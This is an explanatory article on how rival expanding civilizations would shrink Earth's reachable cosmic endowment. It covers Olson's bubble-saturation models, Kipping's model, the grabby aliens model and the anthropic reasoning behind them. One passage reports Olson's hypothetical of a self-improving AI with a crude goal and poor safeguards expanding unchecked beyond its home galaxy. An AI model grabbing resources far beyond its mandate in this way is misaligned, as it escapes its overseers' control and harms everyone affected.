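# Competition from other civilizations for the cosmic endowment: Olson's expansion models and the grabby aliens model

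## What one civilization could reach alone, and how neighbours reduce it

The *cosmic endowment* is the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Most estimates of its size assume there are no civilizations elsewhere in the universe. Since the mid-2010s, a handful of researchers have studied how those estimates change if other civilizations take galaxies before anyone from Earth arrives. The two main models come from the physicist S. Jay Olson, whose first paper on the subject appeared in 2015, and from the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors, who published the "grabby aliens" model in 2021. Both models describe *expanding civilizations*, which spread in all directions at a steady speed until they meet another civilization.

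Most people who have worked on the engineering don't think travel between galaxies is the main obstacle to expansion. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argued that a civilization already spanning many stars would find it fairly simple to launch probes towards every galaxy within reach. The probes would have to copy themselves from local material and survive very long, very fast flights. Nobody has built such a machine, so every number in this field assumes that one is possible.

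### Why reach is finite

The space between groups of galaxies is stretching. Cosmologists track this with a scale factor, $a(t)$, set to 1 today. Dividing an ordinary distance by the scale factor gives the *comoving distance*, which stays nearly constant between galaxies as the universe expands. A region's comoving volume is therefore a good stand-in for the amount of matter in it. All distances and volumes from here on are comoving.

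A probe that holds a steady speed $v$ relative to the galaxies it passes covers a distance of

$$R = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{v}{a(t)}\,dt$$

if it leaves now, at time $t_0$, and never stops. The scale factor sits in the denominator, so each billion years of flight buys less distance than the one before. Whether the total is finite depends on how fast $a(t)$ grows. In the standard cosmology dark energy makes the expansion accelerate, and lengths eventually double every 12 billion years. Each doubling time then adds half as much to the journey as the last, and the sum converges, as $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots$ does. Cosmologists often replace ordinary time with *conformal time*, a rescaled clock on which light always covers comoving distance at the same rate, so that the whole infinite future fits into a finite interval.

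The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that light released at the Big Bang could travel 62.9 billion light-years in all and has already travelled 46.4 billion. That leaves 16.5 billion light-years for anything setting out today. The *reachable universe*, the region that something leaving Earth now at a stated speed could ever reach, is thus at most a ball of that radius. Its volume is about $1.9\times10^4$ cubic billion light-years, or 4.5 percent of the observable universe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field already lie beyond this edge.

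The limit on how far a civilization could reach depends on the accelerating expansion of the universe. If dark energy weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, a probe could keep reaching new galaxies indefinitely. Ord points out that a civilization would still eventually meet others on every side, however rare they were, provided the chance of their arising was not exactly zero. Its domain would therefore be finite, and only its rivals would limit its size.

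### Speed, and why galaxy counts disagree

Because $v$ multiplies the whole integral, a probe at half the speed of light gets half as far as light does, and the volume it opens up is one-eighth as large. Reach goes with the cube of speed. At 80 percent of light speed the reachable volume is 51 percent of the maximum, and at 10 percent it is a thousandth. (Below roughly 2 percent the local arrangement of galaxies starts to matter and the neat scaling fails.)

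The cube law has a condition attached. Expansion drains momentum from anything coasting through space, so a probe launched once and left alone slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives figures for a launch at half light speed. A single push carries the probe about 4.0 billion light-years. Constant re-acceleration takes it to 7.7 billion, which is nearly seven times the volume, and one refuelling stop every billion years achieves almost as much. (Sandberg used a slightly smaller horizon than Ord's, hence 7.7 and not 8.25.)

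Olson's models assume that probes or the expanding front keep a steady speed. In Olson (2015), *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, the probes hold their speed by gathering fuel on the way. In Olson (2022), *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, each newly settled galaxy launches fresh craft at its neighbours, and the front advances at a nearly constant speed. Relaunching from each galaxy seems more natural, since a civilization that settles every galaxy on its path is stopping constantly anyway.

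Published counts of reachable galaxies mix these effects with another one. A LessWrong post, *What are the claims/arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours?*, lists Armstrong and Sandberg's totals as 116 million galaxies at 50 percent of light speed, 762 million at 80 percent and 4.13 billion at 99 percent. The totals fall much more steeply at lower speeds than a cube law predicts, as one would expect if the probes coast. Ord puts 20 billion galaxies inside the light-speed limit, about five times the total at 99 percent, and the small increase in speed cannot account for that difference.

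Most of the gap comes from what people count as a galaxy. Small, faint galaxies vastly outnumber large ones, so the total depends on the cut-off chosen. Ord uses a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light-years. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses a conventional round figure about a third as large, which would put only some 5 billion galaxies in the same ball. Kipping suggests counting stars, which avoids the arbitrary cut-off, but the star counts also differ. Kipping's density implies roughly $5\times10^{20}$ stars within reach, while Ord's range starts at $10^{21}$. It is safer to compare shares by volume, which don't depend on either count.

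### Delay

A lone civilization has little reason to hurry. Ord estimates that the reachable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in 5 billion. Waiting a million years would shrink the reachable volume by 0.02 percent, and waiting 100 million years would shrink it by 2 percent. Ord concludes that even a very long delay would be worthwhile if it noticeably improved the speed of the probes or the odds of surviving to launch them.

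Waiting a billion years to set out would reduce the reachable volume by about a fifth. A civilization setting out 10 billion years from now could reach only 15 to 17 percent of what Earth can reach today, depending on the cosmological parameters used. In about 150 billion years, nothing will be reachable beyond the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours.

Rivals from earlier in cosmic history would have had a longer reach as well as a head start. A civilization that began expanding 5 billion years ago could have reached 2.6 to 2.7 times the volume reachable from Earth today. If one had started a billion years after the Big Bang, it could have reached about 18 times today's volume.

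### What neighbours do to the total

A civilization that left Earth now and expanded at half the speed of light would, if alone, eventually reach a ball about 8.3 billion light-years in radius. If neighbours 2 billion light-years away on every side started at the same moment and expanded at the same speed, the fronts would meet 1 billion light-years out, a little over 2 billion years from now. Earth's civilization would then have $(1/8.3)^3$, or about 1/570, of the volume it would have reached alone.

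As a rule of thumb:

$$\text{share} \approx \left(\frac{\text{half the distance to neighbours}}{\text{lone reach}}\right)^3$$

For expansion at half light speed this gives:

| Distance to neighbours (billion light-years) | Front stops at | Share of lone volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.17% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 22% |
| 16.6 or more | 8.3 | 100% |

Volume grows with the cube of distance, so how much a civilization can claim depends strongly on how far away its neighbours are. Neighbours 10 billion light-years away take some of what it could reach alone, while neighbours 2 billion away take nearly all of it. Neighbours more than twice as far away as it could reach alone make no difference, because the expansion fronts never meet.

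A civilization with neighbours gains territory by expanding faster than they do or by starting earlier. If everyone in the example travelled at nearly the speed of light, the fronts would still meet 1 billion light-years out and Earth's domain would be the same size as before. Its share of the volume Earth could reach alone would fall to about 1/4,500, because a lone civilization reaches more volume at higher speed.

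Delay also reduces Earth's final volume much more when there are neighbours. If the neighbours start now and Earth waits 100 million years, its final volume falls by about 7 percent, compared with 2 percent if it were alone. Waiting a billion years reduces it by more than half. After about 4.7 billion years, the neighbours reach Earth first and it can no longer launch. Ord's view that delay matters little depends on the universe being otherwise empty, at least out to the horizon.

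The rule is rough in two respects. It counts only the ball that a civilization is sure to get and leaves out the corners between neighbours' fronts. With twelve evenly spaced neighbours, the true domain is about 35 percent larger than the ball. The bigger problem is that real civilizations would presumably be scattered at random, which makes the distance to the closest one a poor guide. Sandberg gives the formula for the average distance to the nearest point in a random scatter. If that distance is 2 billion light-years, each civilization has on average about 47 cubic billion light-years to itself, eleven times what the rule would give. The rule should therefore use the typical distance to neighbours in all directions.

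Another assumption is that fronts stop when they meet. Sandberg defends it by noting that a defender who can turn matter into energy can also destroy what it holds, so an invader would use up resources on the attack and gain nothing. This is a reasonable argument about invaders who want resources, but Sandberg concedes that it fails for those who want something else. Olson reaches the same conclusion by assuming that every expanding civilization has already reached the limits of technology, so none can overrun another with better machines.

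### Reasoning from our own existence

Applying the rule requires knowing the distance to neighbouring civilizations, but nobody has ever seen one. The empty sky is some evidence about that distance, and the fact that humans exist may be too. Philosophers have long disputed how to use the second fact, and two principles dominate the debate.

The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in a chosen reference class, such as all humans or all thinking beings. The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) is the same kind of rule but with the draw made from all possible observers, which favours hypotheses with more observers like you.

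The LessWrong entry *Self Indication Assumption* uses a coin toss to show how SSA and SIA differ. If the coin lands heads, one observer comes into existence, and if it lands tails, two do. You know only that you exist. Under SSA, the probability of tails stays at 1/2, because at least one observer would exist either way. Under SIA, there are three possible observers, one on heads and two on tails, and each gets a probability of 1/3, so tails has a probability of 2/3. Similarly, if one theory of life predicts a hundred times as many civilizations like ours as another, SIA multiplies the odds in its favour by a hundred, while SSA, given only that we exist, leaves them unchanged.

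Expanding civilizations use up the places where later observers could have arisen. In Kipping's model, which is the simplest treatment, the fraction of space still empty today is $e^{-k\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which galaxies give rise to expanding civilizations and $k$ combines their speed and the time they have had to expand. If observers like us arise in proportion to $\lambda$, and only in empty space, their number is proportional to $\lambda e^{-k\lambda}$. This number is small when $\lambda$ is low, because life is rare, and when $\lambda$ is high, because little empty space remains. It peaks at $k\lambda = 1$, where 63 percent of the universe is already taken. SIA thus favours a universe that is already substantially full. Under SSA, our existence is almost no evidence of how full the universe is, since even a universe that is 99.9 percent full has some empty pockets,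 and all observers like us would live in them.

The 63 percent figure is fragile because it assumes that civilizations like ours and civilizations that expand become more common together. If most civilizations stay at home, the universe could contain the many civilizations that SIA favours without any that expand. Kipping also takes the present date as given and does not address why we live now rather than earlier or later, the starting question of the grabby aliens model.

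It does not take many expanding civilizations to fill the universe. Kipping finds that if their fronts move at close to light speed, half of space would be occupied by today if one galaxy in a billion had ever produced such a civilization. At Kipping's galaxy density, that is about five civilizations in a region the size of the reachable universe. At a tenth of light speed, it takes about one galaxy in a million. Biologists cannot yet estimate this fraction to within even several powers of ten, so it could easily fall on either side of these thresholds. Olson, Hanson and later researchers disagree about how common expanding civilizations are and what we can infer about this from our own existence.

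## Olson's models: space filling like growing bubbles

Olson allows that most advanced civilizations may turn inward and stay at home, as some researchers expect. But even a small minority expanding at a large fraction of light speed would end up with nearly all the usable matter in the universe, so the model includes only civilizations that expand. Its main inputs are the speed of expansion and the *appearance rate*, the number of expanding civilizations that arise per unit of comoving volume per unit of time. Its main output is the *saturated fraction*, the fraction of space that expanding civilizations hold at a given time.

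### Assumptions and motives

In the 2015 paper, Olson makes these assumptions:

- Mature technology includes probes that copy themselves and cross intergalactic space at a large fraction of light speed.
- Expanding civilizations appear at random places. Their rate follows the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, which allows time for intelligence to evolve.
- Each one spreads in all directions and takes whatever matter it can use.
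- Nobody retakes space that another civilization holds.

Later papers add that all civilizations expand at about the same speed. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, argues that engineers on Earth are already working on probes for 20 percent of light speed, while the cost must become infinite at some speed below that of light. Every mature civilization should therefore face roughly the same practical speed limit. Differences in speed still matter, because a civilization 20 percent faster than the rest can reach 73 percent more volume.

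Real galaxies clump together, so a civilization would not expand as a perfect sphere. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, tested the spherical approximation on 44,215 simulated galaxies, letting each settled galaxy send probes to every other galaxy within 60 million light-years. The galaxy-to-galaxy routes were on average only 1.1 percent longer than straight lines.

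Olson argues that once a civilization has reached the limits of technology, it can increase its capabilities only by using more matter and energy. It has reason to hurry, because the universe's accelerating expansion keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, and it needs only one self-copying probe to start. Expansion could also start by accident, if someone switched on a self-improving AI with a crude goal and poor safeguards, and the AI had no reason to stop at the edge of its home galaxy. Olson adds that such accidents could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe even if all alien species had renounced worldly gain.

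This assumes that more resources help with almost any goal, but the assumption is weaker for distant resources. Olson showed in 2022 that colonies beyond a certain range can never send a signal home. For a front expanding at half the speed of light, 70 percent of the final volume lies beyond that range, and an AI that cared only about its home planet would gain nothing by settling it. Expansion would still continue if the colonies in each galaxy had their own reasons to settle the next. Olson's argument requires only that some civilizations behave this way, not any particular number, so it leaves the appearance rate unconstrained.

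### Deriving the empty fraction

Olson took the formula for this geometry from Guth, Tye and Weinberg, who had used it for bubbles in the early universe. In some models of that period, bubbles of a new phase form at random places and grow until they fill space, much as steam bubbles form in boiling water.

Pick any point in space and consider whether it is still empty at time $t$. A civilization that started at an earlier time $t'$ now fills a sphere of volume

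$$V(t',t) = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi\,v^3\,\Bigl[\int_{t'}^{t} ds/a(s)\Bigr]^3.$$

A sphere of the same size around the chosen point contains every place from which a civilization starting at $t'$ would have reached that point by now. Let $f(t')$ be the appearance rate. During a short interval $dt'$, the chance that a civilization starts inside this sphere is $f(t')V(t',t)\,dt'$, and the chance that none does is one minus that. The point is still empty only if none did in any interval. Because the appearances are independent, the chances multiply:

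$$g(t) = \prod_{t'}\bigl[1 - f(t')V(t',t)\,dt'\bigr] = \exp\left(-\int_0^t f(t')\,V(t',t)\,dt'\right).$$

The last step works because $1-x$ is very close to $e^{-x}$ when $x$ is tiny. Since the point could be anywhere, $g(t)$ is also the unsaturated fraction of space, and $1-g(t)$ is the saturated fraction. The integral is the average number of civilizations that would have reached a given point if none blocked another. The unsaturated fraction is 37 percent when that number is 1 and 5 percent when it is 3.

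The formula allows civilizations to start inside space that another already holds, where none could arise, and it allows spheres to pass through one another. Neither affects the answer. A phantom civilization that starts inside a real one's sphere and grows at the same speed never grows beyond that sphere, so it fills no new space. Where two spheres overlap, the formula counts the filled space only once.

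This trick requires all civilizations to expand at the same speed. According to *Cosmological phase transitions* (2023), a physics review, the formula is accurate only if real and phantom bubbles together cover exactly the region that the real ones cover alone. A fast phantom bubble that starts inside a slow civilization's sphere could outgrow it, and the formula would then overstate how much of space is filled. When speeds differ, Olson drops the phantoms and multiplies each real front's growth by the fraction of space still empty ahead of it.

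### Rate times speed cubed

$V$ is proportional to $v^3$. If $\alpha$ sets the overall scale of the appearance rate, the exponent becomes $\alpha v^3 s(t)$, where $s(t)$ depends only on the expansion of the universe and on when habitable planets became available. The saturated fraction therefore depends on $\alpha$ and $v$ only through the product $\alpha v^3$. Civilizations that spread a tenth as fast must appear a thousand times as often to fill the same share of space.

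This is why a few fast expanders matter so much. Olson ran one scenario with two kinds of civilization, one spreading at half the speed of light and the other at 1 percent. The slow kind was 100,000 times as common, yet its $\alpha v^3$ was only 80 percent as large.

### The 2015 default scenario

In Olson's default scenario, expansion fronts move at half the speed of light, and civilizations need 0.1 billion years after their probes arrive to take over the matter there. About one expanding civilization appears per 100 cubic billion light-years per billion years. Under these assumptions, space is about 88 percent saturated today.

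A civilization that starts now, in one of the remaining gaps, ends up with 0.31 cubic billion light-years on average. That is roughly 300 times the volume of the Virgo supercluster, but it is tiny next to what the same civilization would reach alone. At half light speed that is an eighth of the light-speed limit of about 20,000 cubic billion light-years:

$$\frac{20{,}000}{8} = 2{,}500, \qquad \frac{0.31}{2{,}500} \approx \frac{1}{8{,}000}.$$

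A very early civilization can expect to claim several hundred times as much space as one that starts today, because it grows into space that is still almost empty. Crowding also changes which strategy works best. Olson compared expansion at 50 percent of light speed with a 10-million-year delay to expansion at 52 percent with a 100-million-year delay. Early starters did better with the higher speed, while late starters did better with the shorter delay.

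Olson chose the default numbers because they give convenient timescales, and explicitly did not present them as the most probable. The 1/8,000 figure therefore illustrates how severe crowding can get, and is not a forecast of humanity's share.

### Where two fronts meet

The boundary between two civilizations runs through the points that both fronts reach at the same moment. It is easiest to find in conformal time, written $\eta$, where each front advances at a constant rate. Suppose civilization $i$ starts at $\eta_i$ and a point lies at distance $r_i$ from its home. The fronts arrive together where

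$$\eta_1 + \frac{r_1}{v_1} = \eta_2 + \frac{r_2}{v_2}.$$

With equal speeds and equal starting times, this reduces to $r_1 = r_2$, a flat plane halfway between the two homes. If the speeds are equal but civilization 1 starts earlier, then $r_1 - r_2 = L$, where $L$ is the distance its front has covered when civilization 2 launches. Because the difference between the two distances is constant, the boundary is a hyperboloid, and it curves around the late starter. If the homes are a distance $D$ apart, the late starter's front stops $(D-L)/2$ from its home in the direction of the rival. Directly away from the rival, it reaches as far as it would alone.

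Olson works out only the equal-speed case, but the same condition covers unequal speeds. If both start together, $r_1/r_2 = v_1/v_2$, and the boundary is a sphere that encloses the slower civilization (provided the slower one could reach that far at all). Take homes 3 billion light-years apart, with one front at 80 percent of light speed and the other at 40 percent. They first meet 1 billion light-years from the slower civilization's home, and the faster one then closes in behind it. The slower civilization ends up with about 3 percent of the volume it would have had alone. If both had moved at 40 percent, it would have kept two-thirds. (It gets slightly more than the sphere if the faster civilization has to fly around occupied space instead of through it.)

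Olson was mainly interested in a young civilization that is about to expand when it sees a rival. Suppose the light now arriving shows the rival at the start of its expansion. While that light travelled a distance $D$, the rival's front covered $vD$, so the head start is $L = vD$. The table applies Olson's volume formula to a rival seen 3 billion light-years away, with both civilizations expanding at the same speed.

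| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Observer's final volume (cubic billion light-years) | Share of lone volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 290 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 860 | 35% |
| 0.75 | 1,350 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 910 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 120 | 0.6% |

A higher speed limit increases the observer's final volume up to about 75 percent of light speed. Above that, the rival's larger head start takes away more volume than the extra reach adds. Distance from the rival offers surprisingly little protection. At most speeds, the final volume differs by only about a factor of two between a rival just outside our own supercluster and one 8 billion light-years away, which is about the furthest at which a rival could plausibly have arisen in time to be seen.

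Two visible rivals can be much worse than one. If they appear 90 degrees apart in the sky, each 3 billion light-years away, they block the observer in every direction when expansion is faster than 76 percent of light speed. Olson notes that these are best cases, because they assume the observer sees each rival at the earliest possible stage and meets no others later.

### Setting the rate from humanity's date

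Biology leaves the appearance rate very uncertain, so Olson's later papers constrain it using the date at which humans appeared. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson 2018) considers all past and future civilizations at humanity's stage that arise in galaxies no expander has reached. Their numbers over time follow $f(t)g(t)$, the supply of suitable planets multiplied by the space still empty.

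Without expanders, the average such civilization would appear 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, with a standard deviation of 5.3 billion years. Humanity, at 13.75 billion years, would be slightly early but ordinary. Expanders remove the later arrivals, which makes the average earlier and humanity late by comparison. Olson assumes how late humanity is and then solves for the rate that would produce that lateness. As Olson acknowledges, this is self-sampling reasoning, applied to when we appeared instead of to the fact that we exist.

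The rates and visible numbers below are Olson's. The saturated fractions follow from them through the formulas above.

| Humanity's date | Rate at half light speed (per cubic billion light-years per billion years) | Space saturated today | Average number visible at 0.5 of light speed | Average number visible at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.00015 | 3% | 0.24 | 0.013 |
| One standard deviation late | 0.0020 | 37% | 3.2 | 0.17 |
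| Two standard deviations late | 0.0074 | 82% | 12 | 0.61 |

By this test, the 2015 default rate of 0.01 would make humanity more than two standard deviations late, which is a good reason to treat the default scenario as too crowded.

The test is much better at excluding high rates than at supporting any particular low one. With a rate of zero, humanity would be about a fifth of a standard deviation earlier than average, which is unsurprising, and placing us exactly at the average date is a choice. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, also tried the rate that makes our actual date most likely, which gives about 22 percent of space saturated today. For a rough upper limit, Olson uses an exponent of 1, or 63 percent saturated, which would put humanity among the last 7 to 10 percent of civilizations like ours. Kipping's SIA argument also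 gives 63 percent, because both calculations maximise the same function, $xe^{-x}$, but Kipping treats the figure as the favoured value rather than a ceiling.

Olson (2017), in *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds*, argues that under this test, early gamma-ray bursts can make visible rivals more likely. Some researchers have suggested the bursts as an explanation for the empty sky, because they kept wiping out complex life and left nobody else time to appear. But a hostile early universe also means fewer early expanders to displace latecomers, so a higher rate today is compatible with humanity's date. In Olson's tables, the expected number of visible rivals rises from 0.24 without bursts to 0.40 with a realistic burst history, assuming humanity is at the average date and fronts move at half light speed.

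### Why a nearly full universe can look empty

A fast civilization arrives soon after its own light. If it starts a distance $D$ away and expands at a fraction $v$ of light speed, its front arrives $D(1/v - 1)$ after its light in conformal time. At 90 percent of light speed, that delay is only 11 percent of the light's travel time, so most observers are either too early to see the civilization or already inside it. We also know that no expander started close enough and early enough to have reached us, which rules out much of the region we can see as a starting point.

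If a fraction $h$ of the universe is saturated, Olson finds that the chance of seeing at least one expanding civilization from an empty spot is

$$1 - (1-h)^{\,v^{-3}-1}.$$

When half of space is filled, an observer in the unfilled half has a 99 percent chance of being able to see an expanding civilization if it spreads at half the speed of light, but only a 23 percent chance if it spreads at 90 percent of light speed. Civilizations are even harder to see if galaxies take time to change visibly after probes arrive, because a galaxy that looks untouched may already contain probes. In one 2015 scenario, expansion fronts move at 94 percent of light speed and galaxies take 0.8 billion years to change visibly. Space is 98.8 percent filled today in that scenario, yet observers in only 2.5 percent of the remaining space could see any sign of the expansion.

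Astronomers have also not looked very far. The largest search that Olson cites covered about 100,000 nearby galaxies and found nothing. Most of the scenarios put the nearest visible civilization at least 250 million light-years away, and often billions. Olson estimates that even at such distances, the nearest would typically cover about 1 percent of the sky, give or take a factor of ten, which is around 2,000 times the area of the full Moon. To find it, astronomers would have to recognise engineered galaxies from that far away, and nobody knows exactly what they would look like.

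### A check with discrete galaxies

Kipping's 2026 model provides a check on Olson's mathematics because it counts individual galaxies, while Olson's model fills continuous space. Kipping's formula is the same as Olson's except for an extra term in the exponent, which arises because a galaxy can produce its own expanding civilization as well as be reached by a front from outside. That term is negligible whenever expansion between galaxies has a significant effect. With fronts moving at a tenth of light speed and the first civilizations appearing 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe is full today if one galaxy in 240,000 has ever produced an expanding civilization. The extra term then contributes about 0.000004 to an exponent of 0.69.

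Both models assume that civilizations appear randomly and independently and expand as smooth spheres at a single speed, so their agreement does little to test those assumptions. They differ on timing, which changes the results. At a tenth of light speed, Kipping's half-full threshold is about 0.19 civilizations per cubic billion light-years per billion years, while Olson's simplified 2018 model requires a peak rate of about 0.55. Kipping holds the rate constant from the starting date, whereas Olson lets it build up over several billion years, so Kipping's model has more early civilizations, which have the most time to expand. Moving Kipping's starting date back to 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang lowers the threshold another sixfold. Kipping also concedes that the rate cannot stay constant into the far future, when star formation declines and existing stars burn out. Any estimate that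 compares our date with later ones needs a fuller history of when civilizations can arise.

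## The grabby aliens model: our early date as a sign of rivals

Olson's finding that humanity appeared at a fairly ordinary time depends on counting only Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, also count planets that might stay habitable for far longer, and by that count humanity is surprisingly early. They explain this by supposing that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, so that no new civilization can arise much later than ours did. They therefore treat our early date as evidence that rivals exist, whereas Olson uses our date to limit how many rivals there are.

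They call these civilizations *grabby*. A grabby civilization expands at the same speed as all the others, visibly changes the space it holds, prevents new civilizations from arising there, and does not die out unless another displaces it.

### Hard steps

The argument starts from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. In it, advanced life has to pass through a sequence of steps, perhaps including the origins of life and of complex cells. A *hard step* takes, on average, far longer than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never complete even one.

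Suppose a hard step takes $a$ years on average. The chance that it happens within a much shorter time $T$ is about $T/a$. With two such steps, the chance that both happen is $T^2/(a_1a_2)$, but they come in the right order only half the time. For $n$ steps,

$$P(T) \approx \frac{T^n}{n!\,a_1a_2\cdots a_n}.$$

Doubling the time available therefore multiplies the chance by $2^n$. With six hard steps, a planet habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce advanced life as one habitable for 5 billion.

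The same model can be used to estimate $n$ from Earth's history. On the rare planets that complete every hard step in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, even if some are much harder than others, and the time left after the last step is about as long as the gap between steps. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared after roughly 0.4 billion, which suggests 12 or 13 hard steps. About 1.2 billion years remain, which suggests three or four. These estimates differ so much that $n$ remains uncertain. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. Slow but easy steps would lower the estimate, because they use up time. Hard steps that happened before life reached Earth, or that are still ahead of us, would raise it.

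### Why humanity looks early

To get dates for the whole universe, the model combines the power law with the history of star formation and the lifetimes of planets:

$$\alpha(t) \propto \int_0^t x^{n-1}\,\varrho(t-x)\,S(x)\,dx.$$

Here $\alpha(t)$ is the rate at which advanced life would appear at date $t$ if no civilization prevented another from arising, $\varrho$ is the rate at which suitable stars form, and $S(x)$ is the fraction of planets that stay habitable beyond age $x$. Much depends on small stars, because the smallest red dwarfs last about 20,000 billion years, while the Sun lasts about 10 billion.

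If red dwarfs are as hospitable to advanced life as larger stars, and the longest-lived planets last more than a trillion years, less than 1 percent of advanced life appears before today, whatever the other inputs. A shorter maximum lifetime makes our date less unusual, but with six hard steps, humanity is still in about the first 11 percent even if no planet lasts longer than 10 billion years. Our date looks ordinary only if planets are short-lived and there are few hard steps.

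Alternatively, a deadline could explain why we appeared so early. If expanding civilizations reach everywhere within the next several billion years, planets around red dwarfs have little more time to produce a civilization than Earth had, and the civilizations that would have arisen in the far future never do.

### Three parameters

In the grabby aliens model, the chance that a grabby civilization has arisen at a given place by date $t$ is $(t/k)^n$, and it drops to zero once another civilization's front arrives. The only free parameters are the timescale $k$, the power $n$ and the speed of expansion, and Hanson and colleagues think they can estimate each to within a factor of about four.

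Our own date fixes $k$. If humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within the next ten million years or so, and nothing about our place and time is unusual for such a start, then today is a random draw from the starting dates of grabby civilizations, and $k$ must put those dates around now. This works even if humanity never expands. The paper compares it to judging a strange planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, which is a fair estimate even if you don't jump. The inference is also SSA reasoning, with civilizations in place of individual observers.

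The estimate of expansion speed is based on the fact that we see no alien domains in the sky. In the simulations, a visible domain usually looks much larger than the full Moon, so astronomers are unlikely to have missed one if it looked at all different from untouched space. But if the fronts move fast, most places from which a rival could be seen are already inside its domain, as in Olson's model. For each combination of power and speed, the team compared the number of new grabby civilizations that see no others with the number that see at least one. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit our empty sky badly, especially at high powers. The team estimates that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

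### What the simulations give

Each run scatters 100 million candidate civilizations through a box whose opposite faces are joined, with starting dates that follow the power law. The program goes through the candidates from earliest to latest and deletes any that the expansion front of an earlier survivor would already have reached. Halving the expansion speed halves all the distances and changes nothing else about the pattern, so one set of runs for each $n$ covers every speed.

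Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations hold 40 to 50 percent of space today. Each will end up with between $10^5$ and $3\times10^7$ galaxies. If humanity's descendants expand, they will meet a grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The paper gives detailed figures for two scenarios. The ranges below cover the middle half of grabby civilizations.

| | $n=6$, half light speed | $n=12$, three-quarters light speed |
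|---|---|---|
| Starting date (billion years after the Big Bang) | 15.3–21.2 | 13.5–16.0 |
| Wait until contact (billion years) | 0.49–2.2 | 0.19–0.88 |
| Space already held at the start | 17–68% | 19–71% |
| Width of largest visible rival | 8–52° | 0–18° |

Olson's formula for the filled fraction, $1-e^{-E}$, gives the 40 to 50 percent without a simulation. In the simplified cosmology of the simulations, the appearance rate grows with conformal time as $\eta^{3n-1}$ and the exponent $E$ grows as $\eta^{3n+3}$. Averaging the filled fraction over everyone who manages to start gives

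$$1-2^{-n/(n+1)},$$

which is 41 percent for $n=3$, 45 percent for $n=6$ and 47 percent for $n=12$. The number of hard steps barely matters here. It matters much more for spacing, because a higher power squeezes the starting dates together, which makes for smaller domains and earlier contact.

In the half-light-speed scenario, more than three-quarters of grabby civilizations can already see a rival when they start. Humanity can't, so if that scenario is right, we are unusual and our wait for contact is probably longer than the table suggests. Conditioning on the empty sky also makes us early again. Today's date, 13.8 billion years, is in the earliest quarter of the starting dates in the first column. That is much less surprising than being in the first 1 percent, but even with the deadline we aren't entirely typical.

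### The share of lone reach

The paper's galaxy counts include very small galaxies, at a density of about 2 million per cube a billion light-years on a side. At that density, a lone civilization expanding at half light speed would reach about 4.7 billion galaxies, and a domain of $10^5$ to $3\times10^7$ galaxies is 0.002 to 0.6 percent of that. The paper doesn't state which speed the range assumes. If it assumes light speed, the default in the simulations, the shares are one-eighth as large. For a given number of hard steps, the share doesn't depend on speed when both figures use the same one, because the number of galaxies in a domain and the number a lone civilization would reach both grow with the cube of the speed.

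The published counts look too low, however. To turn model distances into light-years, Hanson and colleagues let light cover 13.8 billion light-years between the Big Bang and today, which ignores the stretching of space along the way. The comoving distance is about 41 billion light-years in their simplified cosmology and 46 billion in the real one. Correcting this makes every distance about three times as long and every galaxy count about 27 times as large. If today is the median starting date, Olson's formula gives these average domains:

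| Hard steps | Average share of lone reach |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9% |
| 6 | 1.4% |
| 12 | 0.2% |

The earliest civilizations pull these averages up, since they get the largest domains.

The contact times don't rely on the faulty conversion, and they give a lower limit on how much a civilization fills, because it can keep growing in other directions after it first meets a rival. In the middle half of cases in the $n=6$ scenario, the ball it fills before that meeting is between 0.0025 and 0.2 percent of what it could reach alone.

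### The resemblance to the Doomsday argument

Some philosophers object that the inference from our early date has the same form as the Doomsday argument. That argument concludes that humanity will probably end soon, because your place in the sequence of all humans would then be ordinary, whereas if trillions of humans are still to come, you are among the very first. The argument from earliness substitutes civilizations for people and a wave of grabby aliens for extinction. Many people think the Doomsday argument must be wrong, though they disagree about why.

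One possible problem with the argument is that our date is surprising only to someone who knows when stars and habitable planets exist but not when they themselves live. Nobody has ever been in that position, so it is hard to say what prior probability such a person should give to a universe full of grabby civilizations. A low enough prior would outweigh the evidence from our date. The prior arguably should be low, because the hypothesis requires very fast travel, near-immortal civilizations, visible engineering and the suppression of newcomers all at once.

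Deciding which observers to count is a harder problem. Grabby civilizations could contain vastly more observers than all young civilizations combined. If those observers count, the typical observer lives later than we do and inside a grabby domain, so finding ourselves early and outside one is evidence against the hypothesis. A defender can reply that the puzzle is about when civilizations at our stage arise, so only those belong in the comparison. That is a reasonable question, and Olson asks much the same one. But whether our early date counts for or against the hypothesis depends on the reference class, and we can't determine the right class from the astronomical evidence.

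### Short-lived planets as the other explanation

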